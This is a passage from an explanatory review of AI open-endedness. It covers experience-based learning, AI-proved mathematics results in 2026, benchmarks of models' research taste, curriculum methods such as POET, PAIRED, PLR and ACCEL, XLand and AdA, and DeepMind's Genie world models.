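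This is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how large the difference in efficiency is. The obstacle may also be temporary. AI agents can log every experiment they run, including the failures, and a later model could learn from those logs without repeating the work. Experience might then be necessary for the first system to reach a given level but not for its successors.

### The plateau forecast and the "Era of Experience"

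In 2024 Hughes and colleagues predicted that the gains from scaling alone "will soon plateau" for foundation models trained on passive data. Passive data is material that already exists, such as web pages, rather than the results of a model's own actions. They cited a projection that developers might soon run out of high-quality text and images.

David Silver, a leader of the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, made a related argument the next year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). According to the blog post *Experience Is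 More Than Reward* (2026), they want agents that live in a continuing stream of experience and keep improving throughout their lifetimes. In a talk covered by Physics World, Silver said that giving an AI what people already know leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

Both papers argue that human data limits AI and that agents can get past this limit by learning from experience. But Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't require an observer or novelty. An agent that spent years making one factory slightly more efficient would be learning from experience, even if an engineer watching it soon stopped being surprised. Evidence that learning from experience works therefore supports their position directly but supports the case for open-endedness only in part.

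Developers have since changed their training methods in the direction that both papers recommended. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that reinforcement learning is behind the recent "reasoning" language models as well as AlphaGo. Usually, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program might run the model's code against tests, compare its final number with the known answer, or pass a proof to Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns from attempts that no human wrote, although people often still supply the problems and the means of checking the answers.

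The forecast is hard to score because leading developers no longer rely on passive data alone. It was wrong if read as a prediction that foundation models would stall. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use computing time when they choose AI experiments to run. Among leading models, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and about every three months after that.

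The acceleration is what one would expect if a new source of training data had removed a limit. However, the benchmark cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger models or better text. In addition, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. A direct test of the forecast would need a series of ever-larger models trained only on passive data.

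### Mathematics in 2026

Recent results in mathematics and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, show how far AI can go beyond existing human knowledge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out several that matter to his field, theoretical computer science. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another is a method for computing Fourier transforms that very slightly beats a speed limit that had stood since the 1960s.

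Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) came later that month. A 3-SAT problem gives you n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, and asks whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst cases would take exponential time with any method, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, so as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the process.

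On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The proofs concern the permanent of an n×n grid of numbers, whose formula is like the determinant's but without the minus signs. Determinants are easy to compute, but Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that both proofs come with Lean versions and use similar techniques.

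Supporters of the open-endedness argument can find considerable support in these proofs. No model could have copied them from its training data, because they did not yet exist. Language models proposed arguments, and an external checker could confirm many of them, which is close to what Hughes and colleagues meant by recombining ideas under an outside measure of validity. Some of the answers also surprised experts. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a suitable source of yes-or-no answers would always let a quantum computer carry out any given quantum operation efficiently. OpenAI's result is that it would, the opposite of what Aaronson says most specialists expected.

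The models also had to invent intermediate ideas. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a strange new kind of code, built recursively. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called it "some alien craziness" in a message that Aaronson published. Long proofs need many such ideas, and the model has to choose them itself, which is a small version of choosing what to investigate.

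Sceptics can point out that people posed all of these problems. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, and Leslie Valiant's conjecture about the permanent dates from the late 1970s. The models went well beyond human knowledge, but on problems that people had chosen. If search and checking can beat every mathematician at the questions mathematicians care about most, an ASI might be an extraordinarily good solver that never poses problems of its own. People could keep supplying new ones, in which case the open-ended system would be people and machines together.

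The sceptics' reading fits the evidence better. Going beyond human knowledge took more than imitating human text, as Hughes and colleagues predicted, but it has not yet required AI that chooses its own questions. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because it has a long list of precisely stated problems and a reliable way to check solutions. In fields without these advantages, deciding what to ask may be a larger part of the work.

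### Can models choose what to investigate?

Edward Hughes, the first author of the 2024 paper, suggested in a 2025 talk that the bottleneck in science may now lie in asking the right questions, according to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025).

The TasteVal benchmark tests part of this ability. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark covers only design and interpretation. It gives a model one of eight problems in AI research, such as how to select data for training a language model. The model decides which experiments to run, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the model reads the reports and chooses the next experiments. This cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip.

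For comparison, 24 experienced researchers worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, with at least two on each problem. The benchmark compares the model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, typically needing less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so we can be fairly confident that the model was more efficient, but not of how much.

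Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the experiments were by having another model sort 540 of the models' official entries into four groups: tuned versions of a known recipe, new combinations of known parts, structural changes to a known part, and entries with a part not found in the literature. None fell into the last group, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs.

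The human experts did not produce any inventions either. Of their entries, 20% were tuned versions, 72% were combinations and 8% changed a known part. A short project with a clear score may reward careful use of existing ideas. The test shows that good results on such problems don't require invention, but it doesn't settle whether models are capable of open-ended invention when a problem calls for it.

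Researchers often have to decide how to measure progress as well as what to try. In variants of four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to build their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score visible.

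Hall and Myers (2026) looked more directly at the choice of question in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*. They asked 19 models for research proposals on American politics. Human and AI graders compared these with summaries of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. The graders rated almost all the leading models released in 2026 above the published papers on research design, but they mostly judged Snyder's questions to be more important. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so the second result may reflect the difficulty of the judgement as much as a weakness of the models.

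*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a snapshot of the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test measures whether a model predicts what people will do next, so it would give no credit for a good question that nobody had thought of, which is what a test of open-endedness most needs to detect.

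A model's ability to judge ideas matters too, because Hughes and colleagues want foundation models to steer open-ended searches towards what people find interesting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. In this field at least, Claude Fable 5 was a weak guide to what experts value. It agreed with the key 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing.

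These studies suggest that models are now very good at choosing the next experiment when given a problem. There is less evidence on whether they can choose the problem themselves, and it is less favourable. Researchers have not settled how to measure this ability.

### Essential for whom?

Whether open-endedness is essential to ASI also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues conclude that progress towards ASI requires systems that produce novel and learnable artifacts for a human observer. But suppose an ASI made discoveries that no person could follow, however long they studied. Those discoveries would not be learnable for people, so the system would not be open-ended for them, but it would still be an ASI because it would still outperform them at a wide range of tasks. Open-endedness as judged by people therefore can't be a requirement for superhuman capability.

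Using a more capable observer as the judge, such as the ASI itself, would avoid this problem. This preserves the claim about capability, but it no longer guarantees that people would learn from the discoveries.

The claim makes more sense as a condition for safety, since people can't properly oversee work that they don't understand at all. Hughes and colleagues say that any open-ended system worth building should be able to help human observers understand what it produces. This is advice about what to build, and a developer who ignored it might still build an ASI.

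They also connect learnability with usefulness, suggesting that people will be interested in superhuman intelligence only as far as they can learn to understand it. This is too strong as a general rule, since doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, and a Lean certificate can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody follows the proof. Understanding still makes a discovery more valuable. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas behind OpenAI's 372 results, they could put those ideas to many new uses, some practical.

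The 2026 results have already made this kind of understanding difficult. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help and had to ask a model to piece together claims scattered across it. The website hosting Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

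A day is far too short to show that something is unlearnable, and Moshkovitz herself thought there was a lot to learn from the proofs. People can also make an AI's discovery easier to follow. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking the argument, then simplifying and clarifying it.

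## How can a program invent training tasks for an agent?

People posed the mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026. A program that trains an agent without tasks from people has to invent its own, and most of the tasks it might invent are too easy or too hard to be useful. For example, an agent learning to reach the exit of a maze soon masters an empty room, and it can never succeed if a wall blocks the exit. The useful mazes are between these extremes, and the program has to choose different ones as the agent improves.

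*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) explains why two simple methods of inventing tasks work badly. Domain randomisation chooses each environment's settings at random, regardless of what the agent can do. Randomly placed blocks rarely form corridors, so the agent mostly sees scattered obstacles instead of mazes. Minimax training adds an adversary, a second program that earns reward by lowering the agent's score. The adversary can minimise that score by blocking every exit, which makes the task impossible.

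### POET

The algorithm POET, an early attempt at Clune's third pillar, measures difficulty by having agents try each new task. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on a two-legged robot in a simulated two-dimensional world. A few numbers describe each obstacle course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. The robot gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. A course counts as solved if the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points.

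POET starts with one flat course and one untrained neural network to steer the robot. It then repeats three operations:

- **Inventing courses.** When an agent scores 200 or more, POET can copy its course and change some of the numbers slightly, for example by widening the gaps. It makes up to 512 such copies at a time and discards any on which the agent scores below 50 or above 300. Among the rest, it gives priority to the most novel.
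- **Training.** Each agent practises on its own course. The program tries 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's network and shifts the network towards the copies that scored well.
- **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tries the agents from other courses on each course. If one of them beats the course's own agent, it takes over.

In the main experiments POET kept 20 courses active and retired the oldest first.

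Transferring agents between courses lets POET use skills learned on one course to solve another. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The upright agent then moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After 3,000 rounds of training it scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching gait. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category, which had taller stumps, much rougher ground and gaps at least twice as wide as those in the standard version of the test.

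Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn these courses directly. They took three courses that POET had solved, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps, and trained new agents on each from scratch. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below 230. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling. The comparison favours POET, because the researchers picked courses it had already solved and never required it to solve one that someone else had set.

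A second comparison helped the direct approach by moving the agent from flat ground towards the target through a series of increasingly hard courses. The agent got as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its ancestors. It often solved courses in the easiest category but fell short on the two harder ones. However, the step count left out POET's training on all the other courses in its population, and a full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that POET is efficient, although it does show that a single path is a poor way to reach these courses.

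POET's limits of 50 and 300 points also make sense only for this robot and this scoring rule. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for a human observer, because its mutations are unpredictable but small enough that a course's ancestry is a good guide to its features. They expect POET to plateau once its agents can solve every terrain its settings can describe.

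### Regret and PAIRED

A more general method needs a measure of suitable difficulty that doesn't depend on one game's points. Dennis and colleagues proposed regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the agent's score. They also named the wider problem unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls, and the method chooses settings that suit what the agent can learn next. A complete choice of settings is called a level and written θ.

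If U(π, θ) is the score of policy π on level θ, and π* is the best policy for that level, then

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Three made-up levels show why this is useful:

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maze with a blocked exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A minimax adversary would choose the blocked maze, where the agent's score is lowest. An adversary that maximises regret would choose the solvable one.

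You usually don't know the best achievable score until somebody has solved the level. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), addresses this problem with three learning programs. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train. The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same levels. The environment-generating adversary builds the levels by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.

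In each round of PAIRED, the adversary builds a level, and the protagonist and antagonist each attempt it several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. An impossible level gives the adversary no reward, because both agents fail. The adversary gets the most reward from levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions score higher, the easiest of these levels give the largest reward, because the antagonist finishes them sooner. Once the protagonist has mastered the easy levels, the adversary has to build harder ones.

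Dennis and colleagues proved what the protagonist would learn if this contest settled down. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the adversary and antagonist are also responding to the protagonist as well as any such pair could, the protagonist's policy π_P satisfies

π_P ∈ arg min_π max_{θ, π_A} [U(π_A, θ) − U(π, θ)]

where π_A is the antagonist's policy. In words, the protagonist's worst regret on any level is as small as possible, a standard known as minimax regret. This has a useful consequence for tasks with a sharp difference between success and failure. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, a minimax-regret policy will as well. However, the theorem describes the equilibrium, and nothing guarantees that training will reach it.

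The practical results were more modest. On human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen, PAIRED's protagonist solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained with minimax solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither.

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate also depends on its antagonist. If both agents score 0.3 on the solvable maze in the table, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building similar mazes. Conversely, estimated regret can be high on a simple task that happens to suit the antagonist. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that PAIRED often produced car-racing tracks of this kind.

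### Replaying and editing levels

Training an adversary to build levels is slow and unreliable. *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) takes less compute because it generates levels at random and returns to the ones that seem useful. It scores each level by how badly the agent predicted its own reward there. These predictions are often wrong on levels the agent solves only sometimes, but they soon become accurate on levels it always solves or always fails.

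At each step, PLR either tries a new level or replays an old one. It chooses the old level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

P_S favours levels with high scores. P_C favours levels the agent hasn't visited for a while, since their scores may be out of date, and ρ sets the balance between the two. P_S depends on a level's rank by score. Under the simplest setting, if three levels are stored, P_S gives them probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%, from highest score to lowest.

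The researchers tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the games. When they combined it with the previous leading method, scores on unseen levels were more than 76% higher than with standard training.

PLR had no theory behind it until 2021, when Jiang, Dennis and colleagues pointed out that selecting from random levels is another way to fill the adversary's role. If PLR ranks levels by regret and the agent learns only from replayed levels, PLR has the same kind of guarantee at equilibrium as PAIRED. The agent still tries new random levels so that the program can score them, but it does not update its policy on those attempts. It therefore learns from less data, yet in maze and racing tests it did better on unfamiliar courses.

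Random generation produces fewer useful levels as the agent improves, because suitably hard levels are rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with ACCEL, which combines PLR with mutations like POET's. ACCEL takes a level with high estimated regret, makes a few small edits, such as adding or removing a wall, and tests the agent on the result. If the edited level also has high estimated regret, ACCEL stores it for training and may edit it again later. Starting from empty rooms, this process built up complicated mazes.

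On random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%. In the main walking experiment, ACCEL produced courses about as hard as POET's with less than 0.5% of the practice steps, on a single graphics card. In a second experiment, which used POET's course settings, one ACCEL agent solved 12% of a varied sample of courses from the hardest category, compared with 1% for PLR.

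Despite these figures, ACCEL is not a straightforward replacement for POET. It trains one agent to cope with many courses, whereas POET trains a specialist for each. ACCEL's agents rarely succeeded when Parker-Holder and colleagues tested them on recreations of six of the hardest courses from POET's runs.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own experience. One common estimate is the agent's highest score so far on a level minus the score it now expects. If the agent has never scored above 0.3 on the solvable maze and expects 0.3 again, the estimate is 0, although the true regret is 0.6.

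*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters, using 2,500 levels for a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. The levels ranged evenly from ones the trained agent never solved to ones it always solved. The estimate based on the highest score did not identify the levels the agent solved only some of the time, and it rose slightly with the success rate. Another common estimate, based on how far results exceeded the agent's predictions, identified them only weakly. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

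Their alternative is very simple. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's score is p(1 − p). This is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, when it succeeds half the time. (Rutherford and colleagues call this score "learnability". It rates one level for one agent, whereas the learnability condition in the 2024 definition of open-endedness concerns an observer's predictions about a whole sequence of artifacts.)

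Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), and typically draws half of the training levels from that set. In four test environments, it produced more robust agents than the regret-based methods they compared it with. The gains were clearest on the levels where each agent did worst. The method requires many extra attempts, which fast simulators make practical, and it applies only to tasks with a plain success or failure.

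Exact regret also worked well when Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it, so they blame the estimates and not the theory. But *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) argues that even exact regret has a weakness. Suppose some levels have a regret of 0.5 that practice can't reduce, perhaps because the agent can't see which of two doors hides the goal. Other levels have a regret of 0.4 that practice would remove. An adversary that always picks the highest regret keeps returning to the first group, and the agent never improves on the second. Beukman and colleagues propose moving on to the remaining levels once the worst regret stops falling, although it is hard to tell when that has happened.

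### XLand and AdA

DeepMind applied generated curricula on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D environment. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The world sets the terrain, the objects and the starting positions. The game gives each player a goal that uses "and" and "or" to combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. Players earn reward for every moment that their goal is met.

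The training program kept changing the tasks so that a population of agents continued to improve. Each new generation of agents began by imitating the previous one. The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played. Earning some reward only requires meeting the goal for a moment, but agents trained on a single game often fail completely when the goal changes.

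The next project tested whether an agent, AdA, could work out unfamiliar rules while playing. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added "production rules" to XLand. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. A task can hide these rules from the player, and a wrong combination may destroy an object the player needs. The new version allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. AdA trained on 25 billion of them, made by pairing 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

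During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory. Over many tasks, this taught the network to use its memory to learn within a task. After training, AdA could therefore improve from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights.

Bauer and colleagues compared two ways of selecting tasks. The first compared AdA's scores with those of a policy that does nothing, to filter out tasks that offered little to learn. The second was a version of PLR. Both did much better than random selection, and PLR did best, particularly when AdA had many attempts. The selected tasks grew more complex as AdA improved, although neither method aimed for complexity.

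AdA did better with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. Videos show it trying combinations of objects, finding one that works, and then repeating the solution more efficiently. A separate version trained for two-player tasks learned to divide the work with its partner, although the reward depended only on their shared goal.

The researchers compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few attempts. Each could do some tasks that the other couldn't. People solved one that required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation AdA had rarely met in XLand. AdA solved some that probably required very precise control.

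AdA's overall scores were higher, but the human players reported lag, which may have held them back. Scores were also relative to AdA's performance after extra training on the same tasks. The experiment is good evidence that AdA adapts about as quickly as people in this environment, but weaker evidence about which is more skilled.

### Why AdA's novelty ran out

Hughes and colleagues apply their definition to AdA by treating successive snapshots of the agent as the artifacts. The observer is a person trying to predict what the next snapshot will be able to do. The sequence is novel because the agent gains new skills on unfamiliar tasks. It is also learnable, since the curriculum introduces those skills in an understandable order. They set the time horizon at about a month, and they think AdA would "almost certainly" no longer be open-ended with ten times more computing power.

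This judgement fits Bauer and colleagues' results, which show signs of both suspected limits, network size and task richness. Their agents were still improving when training stopped, but the gains had slowed for every size of network. Larger networks did better on held-out tasks, and so did agents that trained on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. A larger network helped less when the tasks were simpler. The one-month horizon is still an estimate, because the experiments measured scores rather than how well anyone could predict AdA's next abilities.

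XLand's 25 billion tasks are similar because they all combine the same small set of shapes, colours, relations and rules. An agent that has learned to handle these combinations will encounter little that is new in another billion tasks. XLand can't generate a task about grammar or trade, just as POET can't generate a door.

### Judging which tasks are interesting

Widening the space of tasks creates another problem, because endlessly many tasks are learnable but pointless. An agent could practise putting a cup 10 centimetres from the edge of a table, then 11, then 12. Each task might have high regret or a middling success rate, so neither measure would rule it out.

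*OMNI* (2023), short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", uses a foundation model to decide which learnable tasks are worth attempting, based on what the model has learned about human interests from its training data. In experiments, OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was improving.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this approach to environments written in code. XLand's designers had to decide in advance which relations a goal could include, whereas a general-purpose programming language can describe any environment that a computer can simulate. In principle, this comes close to what Clune meant by "Darwin Complete", though in practice the language model's tendencies and the available simulator still limit which environments appear. DeepMind's SIMA 2 also uses a model to set its tasks.

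All of this depends on the model's judgment of which tasks are interesting, and that judgment is hard to verify. Claude Fable 5 judged AI safety proposals poorly, which is some reason for doubt, though tasks in a game may be easier to judge than research ideas. A model that has learned what people already find interesting might also reject an odd task that would have been a stepping stone.

More recent methods still use PLR to choose among the levels they have generated. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) alternates between new levels and stored ones, prioritising stored levels where the agent's predictions were poor or that it hasn't visited recently. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same replay rule. These methods have the agent try a level to find out whether it is worth practising, because that depends on the agent's current skills.

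## How does Genie turn video into worlds an agent can act in?

PLR and ACCEL are good at choosing among the levels a simulator can produce, but they can't add anything the simulator leaves out. Before an agent can practise pouring tea, programmers have to model the teapot, write rules for how the liquid moves and decide how everything looks. Simulators for robots are especially difficult to build, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a report by DeepMind's robotics team. Someone has to make or collect realistic objects, and soft materials and people are hard to simulate accurately. Experts can also take months to match the simulator's images to those of a real camera.

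A learned simulator gets its rules from recordings. A model that accurately predicts online videos of teapots, doors and rivers has learned something about how these things behave. But an ordinary video model produces a whole clip at once, whereas an agent needs a world that responds to each action. Researchers usually train responsive models on recordings that list the action taken at every moment, which online videos rarely include. DeepMind built the first Genie to work without these action records.

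### The first Genie

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a scrolling landscape. They searched for public videos with suitable titles and cut them into 55 million 16-second clips. Many clips showed menus or streamers' faces, so the team rated 10,000 videos by hand, which took about ten hours, and trained a small classifier on the ratings to pick out clear gameplay. This left 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours. In a test with smaller models, training on the selected clips produced better video than training on all 55 million.

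Genie consists of three neural networks. One of them, the video tokenizer, compresses each 160×90-pixel frame into a grid of about 920 tokens, judging by the training totals. Each token is one of 1,024 codes for small visual patterns. The tokenizer also uses earlier frames, so its tokens can carry information about movement. Its decoder turns tokens back into pixels.

The latent action model infers controls, called latent actions, from video, without anyone naming them or recording which buttons the player pressed. During training, an encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and represents the change with one of eight codes. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and the code. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction more accurate.

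A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The code is most useful if it conveys the main change that the decoder couldn't have predicted from the earlier frames, which in a platform game is often the player's move. After training, the codes included recognisable moves such as left, right, jump and doing nothing, and they kept the same meanings in different scenes. The method doesn't separate the player's choices from other unpredictable changes, so a code could also come to represent something like an enemy's sudden arrival. Bruce and colleagues found some benefit in using more codes, but the extra codes made the worlds harder for people and agents to play.

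To check that the controls had an effect, the researchers generated each video twice, once with the latent actions inferred from a real clip and once with random ones. They then compared both results with the real clip:

Δₜ PSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ′)

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how closely two images match. Here xₜ is the real frame at time t, x̂ₜ is the frame generated with the inferred actions, and x̂ₜ′ is the frame generated with random ones. If the actions had no effect, the difference in PSNR would be about zero. At the fourth frame it was 1.91 when the latent action model worked from pixels and 1.33 when it worked from tokens, which suggests that the tokenizer discards some information about movement. Genie's latent action model therefore uses pixels.

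The third network, the dynamics model, predicts the tokens of the next frame from the earlier tokens and latent actions. In training, the program hides at least half of the tokens on average, and the model learns to fill them in. The dynamics model has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets.

### One step of play

Suppose a player gives Genie a drawing of a figure standing on a hill. Play then proceeds as follows:

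1. The tokenizer converts the drawing into a set of tokens, z₁.
2. The player chooses a number from 0 to 7, and Genie looks up the latent action for that number. At first the player doesn't know what each number does, and has to find out by trying them, as with an unfamiliar game controller.
3. The dynamics model takes z₁ and the action and predicts the next frame's tokens, z₂. It does this in 25 passes, filling in more of the frame each time.
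4. The decoder turns z₂ into an image of, say, the figure in mid-jump.
5. The player chooses another number, and the dynamics model predicts z₃ from both earlier frames and both actions.

Genie makes the figure come down after a jump only because characters in the training videos usually did. It has no map of the hill and no rule about gravity.

Each frame took about a second to generate. The training clips ran at ten frames per second, so play was roughly ten times slower than in the original games. Genie's memory also held only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of game time. If the figure walked away from a tree and the tree was off screen for longer than that, Genie had no record of it and might draw something else when the figure came back.

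### Imitating unseen play

Bruce and colleagues also tested whether latent actions could help an agent learn a new game by watching it. They used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels that Genie had almost certainly never seen. The latent action model used its eight codes to label recordings of an expert player, and a new agent learned to predict the code for the expert's action in each situation.

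The researchers then built a simple lookup table to convert the codes into CoinRun's actual controls, using expert moves for which they knew the real action. With as few as 200 of these examples, the agent did as well as one that had learned from the expert's real actions throughout. The table ignored what was on the screen, so the result is good evidence that the codes had consistent meanings. It is not evidence that generated worlds are useful for training, because the agent learned from recordings of CoinRun, not by practising inside Genie.

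The method also worked outside games. A separate 2.5-billion-parameter model, trained on videos of robot arms without any record of their movements, learned controls such as up, down and left, and how a bag of crisps deforms when a gripper touches it. DeepMind did not release Genie or its training data, but *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes an independent reconstruction of the three components. One variant gives the dynamics model an agent's real actions, which avoids errors in inferring them.

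### Genie 2, 3 and 4

Genie 2 moved from 2D platform games to 3D worlds. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) explain in *Genie 2* that a user supplies an image and then plays with an ordinary keyboard and mouse. The model generates each frame by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the previous frames and the latest action. It could often redraw a place correctly after the player had looked away. DeepMind also published some of the model's odd mistakes, including a ghost that appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing.

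Genie 3 starts from a written description and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that the model's visual memory extends back about a minute. Users can type in events during play, such as a change in the weather or a new character. An agent mostly moves around and can't necessarily cause these events itself. Early in 2026, Google opened *Project Genie*, a prototype based on Genie 3, to adults in the United States who subscribe to its AI Ultra plan.

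Genie 4, announced in October 2026, adds sound and relies on several Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni keeps the simulation close to how real things look and behave, while other Gemini models help keep events coherent. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something else. Eligible AI Ultra subscribers gained access on 18 November, according to Rivas and Kumar (2026) in *Genie 4 is now available*.

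DeepMind says visual details in Genie 4 can drift and objects may not persist. These problems are more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around the scene.

| Version | Input | Resolution | Speed | Duration | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1, February 2024 | Image; eight latent actions | 160 × 90 (360p in demonstrations) | About 1 frame per second | Not stated | Remembers 16 frames |
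| Genie 2, December 2024 | Image; keyboard and mouse | 360p | Real time only at lower quality | Usually 10–20 seconds, at most a minute | Can redraw some places that have left the view |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Text; navigation controls and typed events | 720p | 24 frames per second | A few minutes | Remembers about a minute |
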